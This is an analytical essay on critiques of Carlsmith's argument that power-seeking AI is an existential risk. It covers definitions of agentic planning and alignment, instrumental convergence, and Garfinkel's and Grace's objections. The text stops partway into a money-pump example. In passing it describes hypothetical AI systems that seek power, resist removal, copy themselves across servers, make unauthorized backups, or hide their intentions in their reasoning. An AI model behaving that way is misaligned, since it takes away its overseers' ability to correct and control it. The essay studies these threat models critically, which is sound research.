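# Objections to the definitions of alignment and power-seeking in arguments for AI existential risk

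## The six-premise argument and the terms it defines

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or comparable, permanent damage to humanity's prospects. One family of arguments for taking the risk seriously concerns power. An AI system that pursues goals can usually achieve them better with more resources and less human interference, so a capable system with the wrong goals may seek both at people's expense. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking and cite versions of it going back to 2008.

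The best-known detailed version of the argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy. It divides the argument into six premises, defines their terms, and gives each premise a probability. The product of these probabilities is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate above 10%. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the report as a leading formulation of the argument and argues against it on its own terms.

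Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks other AI failures are easier to contain. If a system causes harm without seeking power, the power it already has limits the harm, and it won't resist when people step in. Contamination from a ruined reactor is similar, since it is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. People trying to stop a system that works to get and keep power would face an adversary that may be clever.

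### The six premises

The premises all concern the period up to 2070. Carlsmith picked that date so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted; little in the reasoning depends on it. Slightly shortened, and with Thorstad's labels in brackets, they are:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, meaning AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness (Possibility).
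2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems (Incentives).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, on any input they would meet once deployed, than to build APS systems that would do this but still look attractive enough to deploy (Alignment Difficulty).
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives, together causing something like $1 trillion of damage or more (Power-Seeking).
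5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity (Disempowerment).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (Catastrophe).

Each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones. Someone who thinks APS systems are a century away can still accept premise 4, which concerns only a world where premises 1 to 3 hold. The probability of the whole is then a product:

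P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

where the bar means "given that". The conditions carry vocabulary down the list along with probability. Anyone estimating premise 5 has to suppose that the world contains systems that fit the definition of APS and fail a definition of alignment, so whatever is vague in those definitions is still vague by the time humanity loses control. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which makes them easier to attack one at a time but also makes this dependence easier to miss. (His wording follows a shorter version of the report. Carlsmith, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, announced it for an Oxford University Press collection that Thorstad himself co-edited.)

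### What counts as an APS system

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion. He set this bar lower than "superintelligence" or "human-level AI" because he wanted a condition that any dangerous system would have to meet, and he accepts that some systems that meet it won't be very threatening.

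Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The model case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Carlsmith requires no particular algorithm inside the system, and he doesn't require that it maximize anything. It only has to do something close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behavior by treating it as a planner. By this standard the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero qualify, while thermostats and balls rolling downhill don't. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify on that ground alone, since it may not be choosing its words in order to bring anything about. (Critics dispute whether so relaxed a test can support what Carlsmith later builds on it.)

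A planner has strategic awareness if its models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real world. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the same models to plan. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith grants that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and he places agentic planning on a spectrum of similarity to human planning.

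In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he wrote that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions on a closely related list, so the question of whether a system fits these definitions now applies to products people use.

### Misaligned behavior

Carlsmith defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. He gives the example of an automated trader that loses money because it misjudges whether a stock will rise or fall. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to make money, as they wanted, so its behavior is not misaligned. Misaligned behavior is typically competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than an employee giving a bad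 presentation.

The distinction is less clear than the example suggests. Given the trader's false belief about the stock, its designers would have preferred it to be trying to *lose* money, so in one sense it was trying to do something they didn't want. Carlsmith raises this puzzle in a footnote and falls back on the common-sense reading. He says he has no rigorous account of when to blame objectives and when to blame something else. "Unintended" is imprecise too. If a company expects that its system will probably grab power in ways the company would dislike, and deploys it anyway, Carlsmith counts the result as unintended, though he admits that the choice isn't especially principled.

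The concept can still be useful, since many good concepts have hard cases. But premises 3 and 4 both contain the phrase "because of problems with their objectives", so uncertainty about how to sort failures into bad objectives and bad judgment makes it unclear what those premises mean.

### Four kinds of alignment

A system is fully aligned if it shows no misaligned behavior on any physically possible input. Carlsmith illustrates how wide this range is with a bridge in Indiana that is hit by a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometer asteroid and a bolt of lightning in the same millisecond, which is far-fetched but physically possible.

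His demands on the system across that range are more modest. It may make mistakes, even disastrous ones, so long as they don't come from bad objectives. It doesn't need to share all its designers' values. A house-cleaning robot doesn't need views on politics, and a system that shuts itself down or asks a human whenever it meets something strange could qualify. Its good behavior also doesn't have to survive direct tampering with its internals, just as a soldier's loyalty doesn't have to survive brain surgery.

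A system is practically aligned if it shows no misaligned behavior on any input it will in fact receive. Practical alignment therefore depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. Two identical copies of a program could differ in practical alignment if only one of them meets a situation that triggers misaligned behavior.

Most misaligned behavior poses no threat to humanity's future, so Carlsmith narrows the category further. For example, an AI system that runs an electrical grid might be designed to supply both town A and town B, but a flaw in its objectives might lead it, in certain storms, to send electricity only to town A. This behavior is misaligned and could hurt people in town B, but the system isn't trying to gain or keep power. It would be trying to gain power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, and to keep power if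 it resisted removal from the grid. Carlsmith reserves the term "misaligned power-seeking" for active efforts to gain or keep power that are unintended and come from bad objectives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adopts his definition when assessing how much evidence of power-seeking there is.

Applying the same two ranges of input to power-seeking ("PS" for short) gives four terms:

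| | On any physically possible input | On any input it will in fact receive |
|---|---|---|
| No misaligned behavior | fully aligned | practically aligned |
| No misaligned power-seeking | fully PS-aligned | practically PS-aligned |

Full alignment is the most demanding of the four and implies the other three, while practical PS-alignment is the least demanding. The grid system, as described, is misaligned but may well be PS-aligned.

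### Instrumental convergence

Bad objectives and power-seeking don't always occur together, as the grid system shows, so the argument needs a claim that connects them. Carlsmith uses the hypothesis of instrumental convergence. It concerns APS systems that fall short of full alignment and whose misaligned behavior sometimes includes planning, with strategic awareness, toward bad objectives. According to the hypothesis, such systems will usually, unless something prevents it, fall short of full PS-alignment as well.

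Carlsmith argues that power is extremely useful for achieving objectives, "almost by definition". A strategically aware planner is in a position to notice this and act on it. He still presents the hypothesis as an empirical one that could turn out false, and he returns to the grid example to show how. A version of that system could plan with a rich model of the world and still favor town A, but never consider plans that involve seeking power. Ordinary training might produce systems like that. Carlsmith would consider this great news, though he suspects that teaching a system to overlook one especially useful kind of plan while still planning well in other respects would be delicate.

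The hypothesis links *full* alignment to *full* PS-alignment. Even if it holds without exception, it implies only that a misaligned planner would seek power on some physically possible input, which may never arise. Predicting actual power-seeking also requires a claim about which inputs the system will meet. Carlsmith treats this as a separate problem, in which developers try to make a system's objectives safe across some set of inputs and then keep the system within that set. He is much more confident that full PS-alignment will be hard to achieve than that practical PS-alignment will be.

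### Where the definitions enter the premises

Possibility and Incentives use only the term "APS system". Alignment Difficulty introduces alignment, and Carlsmith's restatement of it at the end of the report distinguishes systems that "would be practically PS-aligned if deployed" from systems that would not. Power-Seeking combines the definition of misaligned power-seeking with a damage threshold. Disempowerment concerns the same misaligned power-seeking, and Catastrophe adds only the concept of existential catastrophe. Full alignment and instrumental convergence appear in none of the six premises. They are part of the case for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, so an objection to instrumental convergence weakens the support for those premises without showing that they are false.

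Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking also overlap. Calling a system practically PS-misaligned means that it will seek power in unintended ways on some input it will receive, so once people deploy such a system, part of premise 4 follows by definition. Whether anyone deploys one and whether the damage reaches the trillion-dollar scale are large empirical questions, which Carlsmith discusses at length. But the prediction that an AI system would seek power first appears in premise 3, as part of the definition of "practically PS-misaligned".

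### How a definition can carry an argument

Choosing a definition is not a fallacy, but it becomes a problem when readers think evidence supports a claim that really follows from the definition. That could happen in three ways in this argument.

Carlsmith describes power as roughly the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. We therefore learn nothing about AI from the claim that power is useful for many objectives, because it is true by definition. He also says that he tried to build into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness the assumption that one can predict a system's behavior from its objectives and from what it is able to recognize. This is legitimate, but a more demanding definition of agentic planning makes it less obvious that anyone will build such a system, even as it makes the inference from planning to power-seeking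 safer. The burden of proof therefore shifts to premises 1 and 2.

A term's meaning can also change between premises. If "agentic planning" is defined loosely enough to include AlphaGo, readers can easily agree that companies will have strong reasons to build planners. Power-seeking on the scale of premises 4 and 5 seems to require a more robust kind of planning, in which a system keeps pursuing its objectives in new situations and recognizes that power would help it achieve them. If a reader accepts the early premises in the loose sense and the later ones in the robust sense, each premise looks acceptable but the conclusion doesn't follow. This shift is easy to overlook because these terms come in degrees.

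Lastly, a definition can name a property that nobody can confirm a system has. No developer can test a system on every physically possible input, or list in advance the inputs it will receive over years of use. So although one observed case of misaligned power-seeking shows that a system is not fully PS-aligned, no number of clean tests can show that it is. Carlsmith adds that his definition of agentic planning doesn't require that it be easy to tell whether a system is engaging in it.

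The main objections to the argument's terms each concern one of these points. Thorstad objects that the usual definitions of misalignment cover trivial faults as well as catastrophic ones, so knowing only that a system is misaligned supports very few conclusions. Bales and colleagues observe that the argument presupposes AI systems with goals, and suggest that this assumption may deserve more scrutiny. Thorstad also objects that power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent seeking it, and argues that the theorems meant to connect the two reveal little about how any particular agent will behave. Finally, if alignment depends on behavior on inputs that nobody has observed, it is hard to see what evidence could settle whether a system is aligned.

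Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism. When he introduces agentic planning, he writes that "muddyness about abstractions in this vicinity is one of my top candidates" for how arguments like his might mislead. He repeats the warning for instrumental convergence, noting the danger of sliding between weaker and stronger concepts. He considered dropping the word "alignment" and speaking only of unintended or catastrophic behavior, but kept his concepts because he thought the case for expecting power-seeking was strongest when it relied on something like planning toward objectives. By 2025 he thought his earlier work had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous." He now argues that, besides asking whether an AI system has some incentive to seek power, one has to weigh its chance of success, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best alternative is by its own standards.

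## Alignment as a yes-or-no label

By Carlsmith's definition, a system is practically aligned if it shows no misaligned behavior on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. A single input on which it does is enough to make it not practically aligned. The label doesn't depend on how many such inputs there are, how much harm the system does on them, or whether anyone can undo that harm. A delivery robot that once takes a forbidden shortcut because of a flaw in its objectives therefore gets the same label as a system that seizes a power grid.

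Narrowing the definition to power-seeking helps only partly, because the label still covers failures of very different severity. Carlsmith grants that some misaligned power-seeking isn't particularly harmful, and says he won't try to narrow the category further. A footnote gives Ben Garfinkel's example of a robotic police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise takes instructions from humans. That robot is practically PS-misaligned, and so is a system that copies itself onto thousands of servers and fights every attempt to remove it.

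Critics object that a yes-or-no label hides differences of degree. They also object that it presents alignment as a fact about the system, when it depends on where and for whom people use the system.

### Rare lapses and heavy use

Suppose that an AI agent misbehaves on one input in a billion because of a flaw in its objectives, and that people give it ten billion inputs over its lifetime. If the lapses are independent of one another, the chance that it never lapses is

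(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.005%

so the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 99.995%. The agent is all but certain to be practically misaligned. If people gave the same agent only a million inputs, it would have a 99.9% chance of being practically aligned, with nothing inside it changed.

The label can even rank a less reliable system above a more reliable one. An agent that misbehaves on one input in a hundred but handles only ten inputs has about a 90% chance of counting as practically aligned. An agent that misbehaves on one input in a billion but handles ten billion inputs is almost sure to count as misaligned, even though it misbehaves ten million times less often per input. To have a 99% chance of never misbehaving over ten billion inputs, an agent would need to misbehave on only about one input in a trillion.

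The label also depends on what counts as one system. If ten thousand copies of the agent share the ten billion inputs equally, about ten copies will lapse and the other 9,990 or so will remain practically aligned. But if all the copies count as a single system, that system is misaligned.

The arithmetic is kinder to the critics than it should be in one respect, which is that it assumes random lapses. The systems that worry Carlsmith most don't fail at random. An AI that is waiting for a good opportunity to seize power behaves well on a billion inputs because none of them is the opportunity, and its record so far is a poor guide to what it will do when one arrives. (Whether testing could expose such a system is a separate problem.)

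The same arithmetic can also support a strict standard. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, considers the objection that approximate alignment is good enough in practice. He agrees that many applications don't need perfect behavior, but replies that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures across millions of uses. A system that can replicate itself could also spread a single failure to many others, and competition may favor behavior that improves performance at the expense of alignment.

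That is all true, but its importance depends on how much damage each failure does. Ten lapses at $1,000 each cost $10,000. To do the $1 trillion of damage that premise 4 mentions, ten lapses would have to average $100 billion each, more than half the cost of Hurricane Katrina by the figure Carlsmith cites. A zero-lapse standard makes sense where a single lapse could be ruinous. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory storing an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone, and says the building ought to withstand a nuclear attack. The harm one lapse could do justifies the standard in that case, but a yes-or-no label doesn't record how much harm a lapse would do.

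### Slightly wrong goals

Thorstad illustrates the point about degree with an AI system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. On the usual definitions, a system is misaligned if its goals or behavior are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. This system is misaligned because its goal is undesirable. It wouldn't be surprising if most AI systems had a flaw this small, and that wouldn't be cause for alarm.

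The argument for existential risk needs systems that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad suggests two stronger senses of misalignment that might support this:

- *Catastrophic underweighting*: the system assigns significantly less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than it should.
- *Rapid swamping*: the system values some goal so strongly that a feasible amount of success at it could outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity.

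We can write D for how bad the system takes human disempowerment to be, and G for the most it could gain by bringing that about. A system that simply weighs one against the other has reason to disempower people when G is greater than D. Underweighting means that D is too low, while swamping means that G can exceed D. A system might care much less about human disempowerment than it should and still care more about it than about anything it could gain. So rapid swamping is closer to what the argument needs, and that is a strong assumption to make about a system when we know only that its goals are somewhat off.

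The objection also applies to Carlsmith's definitions, but the tea example has to change because those definitions concern behavior. A system with a fondness for green tea is practically PS-misaligned only if it actually seeks power in some unintended way, for instance by taking control of a supermarket's ordering system. But it could do this once, on a small scale, without threatening anyone's future.

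A defender of the argument can reply that small errors in goals can have large effects. Designers often give a system a proxy, an objective that correlates with what they want but isn't identical to it. Carlsmith points out that the correlation can break as the system optimizes harder. If so, we can infer little about the size of the eventual harm from the size of the flaw in the system's goals.

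Thorstad accepts that goals can go wrong in this way but doubts that they do so on the necessary scale. He notes that many of the standard examples involve very simple systems. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that language models understand too much about human aims to make mistakes like these. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumors to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

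The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence about what a system would do. Carlsmith had already written in 2021 that the main difficulty is getting capable systems to pursue our objectives, not getting them to understand those objectives. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is mostly evidence of understanding. Still, Thorstad doesn't need to prove that AI systems have good goals. His objection is that somebody has to argue from "the goals will be flawed" to "the flaws will be of the swamping kind". I think he is plainly right, because calling both kinds of system misaligned doesn't supply that argument.

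### Aligned with what, and for whom

The word "alignment" also has several meanings, and a system can be aligned in one sense and misaligned in another. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings that are common in machine learning research. These meanings differ in both what has to be aligned and what it has to be aligned with.

| Meaning | What has to be aligned | A system is misaligned if |
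|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | measurable behavior on particular tasks | it falls short of doing what its developers or users want |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | its outputs start, sustain or worsen harmful trends in society |
| Takeover Avoidance | whatever highly capable future systems optimize for | it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world |

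An automated trader that loses money by misjudging a stock is misaligned in the sense of Task Reliability, but not in Carlsmith's. A recommender system that maximizes clicks, as its designers asked, is reliable at its task but fails at Social Judiciousness if it makes its users more polarized.

Jha and colleagues also argue that progress on one kind of alignment can set back another. Reducing a model's hallucinations (its confident false statements) protects people from misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which worries people who fear that a competent model will scheme against its overseers. Similarly, training a model to produce reasoning that looks unobjectionable may teach it to hide its intentions. They accept that some work, such as filtering training data, could serve both Takeover Avoidance and Social Judiciousness without reducing Task Reliability much. They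 propose experiments on how often the ideals conflict in practice, which is still an open question.

This ambiguity does little harm to the six-premise argument, because Carlsmith says what he means by the word. It causes more trouble when people offer evidence for the argument. Someone who cites hallucinations as evidence that alignment is hard, and then concludes that AI systems will probably seek power, has switched from one meaning of "alignment" to another.

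*The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024), an essay from the AI Objectives Institute, a research nonprofit, describes a starker version of the yes-or-no label. This "Berkeley Model" sorts advanced AI systems into those that have a human utility function and those that want to take over or eliminate humanity. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is.) The green tea system fits neither description. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, since he allows that a fully aligned system may lack most of its designers' values. Grietzer also criticizes the model for ignoring how markets, governments and companies will shape both what AI systems are like and what people do with them.

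LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whose interests count. He borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. This can go wrong because the agent has the wrong objective, because the principal can't see or check what the agent is doing, or because there are several principals who want different things. A system might be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix therefore suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

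Carlsmith defines misalignment relative to what the designers intended. If a dictator's AI system seizes power exactly as the dictator planned, its behavior isn't misaligned, and Carlsmith explicitly excludes such cases from his estimate. An aligned system may therefore not be good for everyone, but none of the six premises uses "aligned" to mean that.

### Misaligned in hindsight

Misaligned behavior is by definition unintended, so calling a behavior misaligned requires establishing what someone intended. Großmann points out that nobody observes intentions directly. An intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result that the user would have endorsed. Unless people settle which of these they mean before they see the result, they can describe almost any harm as unintended afterward and call the behavior that caused it misaligned.

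He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system would probably have looked aligned by the standards of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe social harm, anyone who judges alignment by consequences would have to call the system misaligned. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by judging people on what they could have known when they acted.

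This is a good argument against defining misalignment by outcomes, but Carlsmith doesn't define it that way. In his example, Bob wants as many paperclips as possible and builds an AI system, Fred, with the same aim. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximize paperclips, even when the attempt backfires or kills Bob.

Hindsight can still affect the label in situations the designers never considered. The designers of a household robot probably never formed any intention about asteroid impacts, so there may be no answer to whether they intended its response to one. Carlsmith suggests that in such cases it may be better to ask whether the behavior "would be unwanted". Somebody has to make that judgment, quite possibly after seeing what the robot did, so Großmann's worry still fully applies.

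Practical alignment depends on the future in another way. If a system works well for nine years and then meets an input that triggers misaligned behavior, it was never practically aligned, even when it was released. This is odd but harmless, as long as everyone treats "practically aligned" as a fallible forecast about a system in a particular setting.

### What the premises already allow for

Carlsmith agrees with critics that alignment depends on the deployment, and his account already covers much of their complaint about context. He notes that practical alignment is relative to a set of inputs. The larger the set on which a system's objectives are safe (its safe set), the less developers have to rely on controlling its surroundings. He calls practical PS-alignment "flexible and contingent" because it depends on how a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact.

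Safe sets also allow for degrees of alignment, but only in a limited way. If one system misbehaves only during storms and another only on Sundays, neither safe set contains the other, so this comparison can't rank the two systems. The size of a safe set also doesn't show how likely the inputs outside it are or how much damage the system would do on them.

Damage first appears in premise 4, which sets a threshold of $1 trillion, and premise 5 requires permanent disempowerment. The green tea system's modest excesses don't meet these conditions, so anyone who says the argument treats a trivial lapse as an existential catastrophe has misread it.

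The total could come from many small incidents, such as ten million that cost $100,000 each. Carlsmith does think that the behavior of many uncoordinated systems could add up to catastrophe, but high costs don't necessarily mean a loss of control. A million wrongful arrests by robots that still obey orders would be a scandal, and perhaps a very expensive one, without bringing humanity much closer to losing power.

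None of this helps with premise 3, which has no damage threshold. It says how hard it is to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways, compared with attractive systems that sometimes do, and a single minor incident puts a system in the second group. That makes the premise rather easy to accept for a product that handles billions of inputs. Yet Carlsmith argues that high-impact failures are much more likely if premise 3 is true. This follows if the premise means that companies are building systems disposed to serious grabs for power, but not if it is true only because an agent occasionally makes an unauthorized backup of itself and an engineer deletes it within the hour.

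So the objection about degree still applies to the step from premise 3 to premise 4, because the support for premise 4 depends on more severe misalignment than the definition requires. Adding a severity threshold to premise 3 could fix this, but the premise would then need a stronger defense and, most likely, a different probability.

### Between full alignment and full control

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes much of this criticism. He distinguishes motivation control (shaping what an AI system wants) from option control (shaping what it is able to do). He thinks people who work on alignment focus too heavily on the extremes, imagining systems that could be trusted with any amount of power, or safeguards that would hold even if a system had the worst possible motives. These cases are reassuring and easier to analyze, but most of what makes people behave well lies between them. Societies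 prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Nobody requires their neighbors to be safe with unlimited power, and Carlsmith questions whether anyone would be.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, offer a standard designed for such intermediate cases. They write about robots that keep learning after their release, and they start from the assumption that some misalignment will always remain. What matters on their account is residual risk, meaning the potential for harm that is left after developers have taken all the available precautions. It is acceptable only if there are credible limits on the harm, if those who impose the risk can justify it to those who bear it, and if people can revise the assessment as circumstances change. A low probability doesn't excuse a catastrophic or irreversible harm, while a fairly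 frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair.

By this standard, the agent with ten minor, reversible lapses in ten billion inputs could pass, while a virus laboratory could fail despite a spotless record. The verdict is still yes or no, but people reach it by weighing factors that the original label leaves out. However, the requirement that assessments stay open to revision assumes that people can still act on a revision, an ability they would lose in the scenario Carlsmith fears.

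A yes-or-no label is also easiest to defend in that scenario. Carlsmith considers an AI system so capable that it could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such a system can choose a route that avoids any methods it dislikes, and it has little reason to fear failure. It only has to prefer the result of taking over to its best alternative, so a slight difference in its goals could determine whether it tries. He finds it worryingly plausible that a system could gain this kind of advantage, especially if AI capabilities advance very quickly. But he doesn't regard it as obvious, because other powerful AI systems would probably exist by then and people could use them as a check.

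The degree of misalignment matters even for a system in that position. A system that dislikes lying or violence can look for a way to take over that involves neither. But if it dislikes people losing control of their future, every route to permanent human disempowerment leads to that outcome, and whether it goes ahead depends on how strongly it dislikes that outcome.

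## Whether "agentic planning" assumes a coherent agent

An AI system can dislike an outcome, or weigh it against a gain, only if it has something like preferences. Premises 3 and 4 assume that it does, since both concern systems that seek power "because of problems with their objectives". By Carlsmith's definitions, a machine that acts at random is fully aligned however much damage it does, because it has no objectives and so none of the damage comes from bad ones.

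Critics object that the argument depends on AI systems being coherent as well as capable. The systems' objectives must be stable enough, and control enough of their behavior, to sustain a long effort to gain power. A system whose objectives kept changing in incompatible ways could still do harm, but it would be unlikely to take over the world.

### Planning as a way of predicting behavior

Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one helps an observer predict its behavior, at least some of the time. This lets him set aside the dispute over whether human brains really choose actions by modeling and rating their outcomes.

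This standard leaves a lot open. Among other things, he says he doesn't assume that a planner:

- maximizes expected utility, or contains an explicit formula for its objectives
- plans in all circumstances
- has objectives that are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances
- has any objectives of its own when nobody has given it a task
- can modify itself or keep learning
- can do anything besides answer questions

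He also allows a planner to consist of parts that don't plan. To automate a chief executive's job, a company might use one system to predict how a plan would affect earnings, a second to generate plans that the first rates highly, a third to predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the plan into tasks. The combined system is trying to raise earnings in a legal and ethical way, even though none of its parts is.

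So the argument does not assume a perfectly rational maximizer. But Carlsmith also doesn't assume that a system's objectives stay constant, and this creates a different difficulty. If treating a system as a planner works in one setting, that is evidence that it will work in similar settings. Assuming that AlphaGo wants to win at Go helps an observer predict how it will play, but not what it would do with a bank account. Power-seeking on the scale of premises 4 and 5 would happen in situations that nobody has observed, so predicting it requires some reason to think that the system's objectives carry over to them.

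### Garfinkel's couch potato

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed a draft of the report, and Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* contains his comments and Carlsmith's replies. Garfinkel found the draft much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but he was nervous about how heavily it relied on the concept of an AI system's objectives. He thought the word "objectives" led readers to imagine agents that are "activist, single-minded, non-parochial", although planning can in principle produce any behavior.

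Garfinkel's counterexample is a couch potato who spends most days at home playing video games. This person makes plans, such as considering a trip to the gym and deciding against it, and understands well enough how power is useful. If we describe them as a bundle of objectives, each pursued with great force, their laziness seems to depend on an extremely unlikely balance among those objectives. Garfinkel compares this to strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and hoping that it stays put. He doesn't think human laziness is fragile in this way, and he doubts that slightly changing a couch potato's objectives would produce someone who tries to seize power.

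Carlsmith replies that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as eating snacks and avoiding hassle, and that they will seek power if it is easy enough to get; most would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He adds that the relevant comparison is with a couch potato who outperforms the best humans at science, hacking or military strategy, and whose modest wishes might become dangerous with that much ability. But he grants that some excellent scientists resemble couch potatoes in many respects, so it isn't hard to imagine increasing a system's scientific ability without making it much more power-hungry.

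The jumping jacks example shows only that a couch potato responds to incentives. It leaves open whether they would hurt anyone to get the money. Accepting a gift takes almost no effort and harms nobody, while disempowering humanity means overcoming people who resist.

Garfinkel's next example concerns what counts as an objective. Suppose developers use human feedback to train a planning system to avoid violence and to stay out of doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that specific door, while its aversion to violence generalizes well. In a new building, it stays peaceful but sometimes walks through fire exits. This system is misaligned by Carlsmith's definition, yet it has no tendency to seek power. It can stay peaceful without overlooking the benefits of violence, because it can consider a violent plan and rate it badly.

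Carlsmith called this a useful type of example and agreed that the system's flaw, giving too little weight to a constraint, is much less obviously a reason to seek power. He drew what he called a hazy contrast between objectives to bring about outcomes and objectives about how to act, and said that his framing intentionally covered both. This is a significant admission because "problems with their objectives" includes a missing rule about doors, while the plausibility of instrumental convergence comes from systems with goals that power would help them achieve.

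Garfinkel makes a related point with the example of a toy car. The car first chooses whether to turn on its engine, and if it does, it chooses its speed at each of several steps. With ten steps and three possible speed changes at each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to drive and one way to stay parked, so nearly all possible goals about the car's path favor starting the engine. Human trainers could still easily teach the car to leave it off. Allowing a hundred speed changes per step would raise the number of ways to drive to 10²⁰ without making the training any harder. Garfinkel accepts that this might not hold for more complex systems or for systems that plan. But his example shows that counting the goals that favor an action is a poor way to estimate how hard it is to train a system not to take it.

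Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning leaves it unclear which systems plan. He and Garfinkel, a careful reader of the definition, disagree about neural networks with fixed weights that pass each input through their layers only once. Garfinkel thinks of planning as a way of improving a system's behavior by using a simulation in place of real experience, so he doubted that such a network could plan at all. Carlsmith thinks it could simulate several actions internally and choose between them, and he would count that as planning.

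Garfinkel suggested that the best evidence of planning would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more time to think. Many language models now do, when they work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. This makes it harder to deny that current AI systems plan, but it doesn't show that they have lasting objectives.

### Goal-directed enough to sell

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) distinguishes two properties that people often call goal-directedness. Markets and training may well favor systems that are goal-directed in some sense, but the argument for catastrophe needs a kind of goal-directedness that implies a drive to control everything, which may be a different property.

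Utility maximization tends to imply such a drive. A utility maximizer always takes the action that is best according to one fixed way of scoring outcomes, given its beliefs. Under many ways of scoring them, any resource that could raise the score even slightly is worth having. Grace imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but the agents will still conflict if both need the same energy.

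No physical system maximizes utility perfectly, because the calculations are intractable. Grace calls systems that push toward certain outcomes without being maximizers "pseudo-agents", and she places them on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, a system that also operates the windows is further along, and a system that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees is near the other end. Humans are somewhere in between.

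Systems fairly low on this spectrum could still be useful. A household robot might keep the house tidy using an enormous list of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing in its design would cause it to become more consistent. Grace also thinks buyers have reasons to avoid the far end of the spectrum. If goals are hard to state safely, a system that pursues its stated goal relentlessly will often annoy its owner long before it threatens anyone else. She notes that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

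This reassurance may not extend far, because the robot's reflexes would fail in a house with an unfamiliar layout, and many of the tasks that companies most want to automate are similarly unfamiliar. Carlsmith argues that planning is especially valuable in complex, novel environments that allow little trial and error. But he also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task will require. For example, one might have expected driving to require broad understanding, yet self-driving cars managed with very little.

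Grace described one future in which demand is mainly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That looks less likely now that AI companies are building agents to carry out long projects. In another future Grace described, which fits better, AI systems make strategic plans and forecast business conditions to make Walmart profitable, but they don't try to manipulate everyone's brains, because they weren't designed to behave that way. Current demand for agents doesn't rule this out, since a company can want an AI that plans its supply chain without needing one that is interested in controlling the universe.

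### Money pumps

A family of results known as coherence arguments might seem to close the gap between ordinary planning and utility maximization. The simplest involves an agent with circular preferences. Suppose that an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay $1 to swap any drink for one it likes better. It starts with tea, and a trader offers it three swaps in turn:

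1. tea for juice, for $1
2. juice for coffee, for $1
3. coffee for tea, for $1

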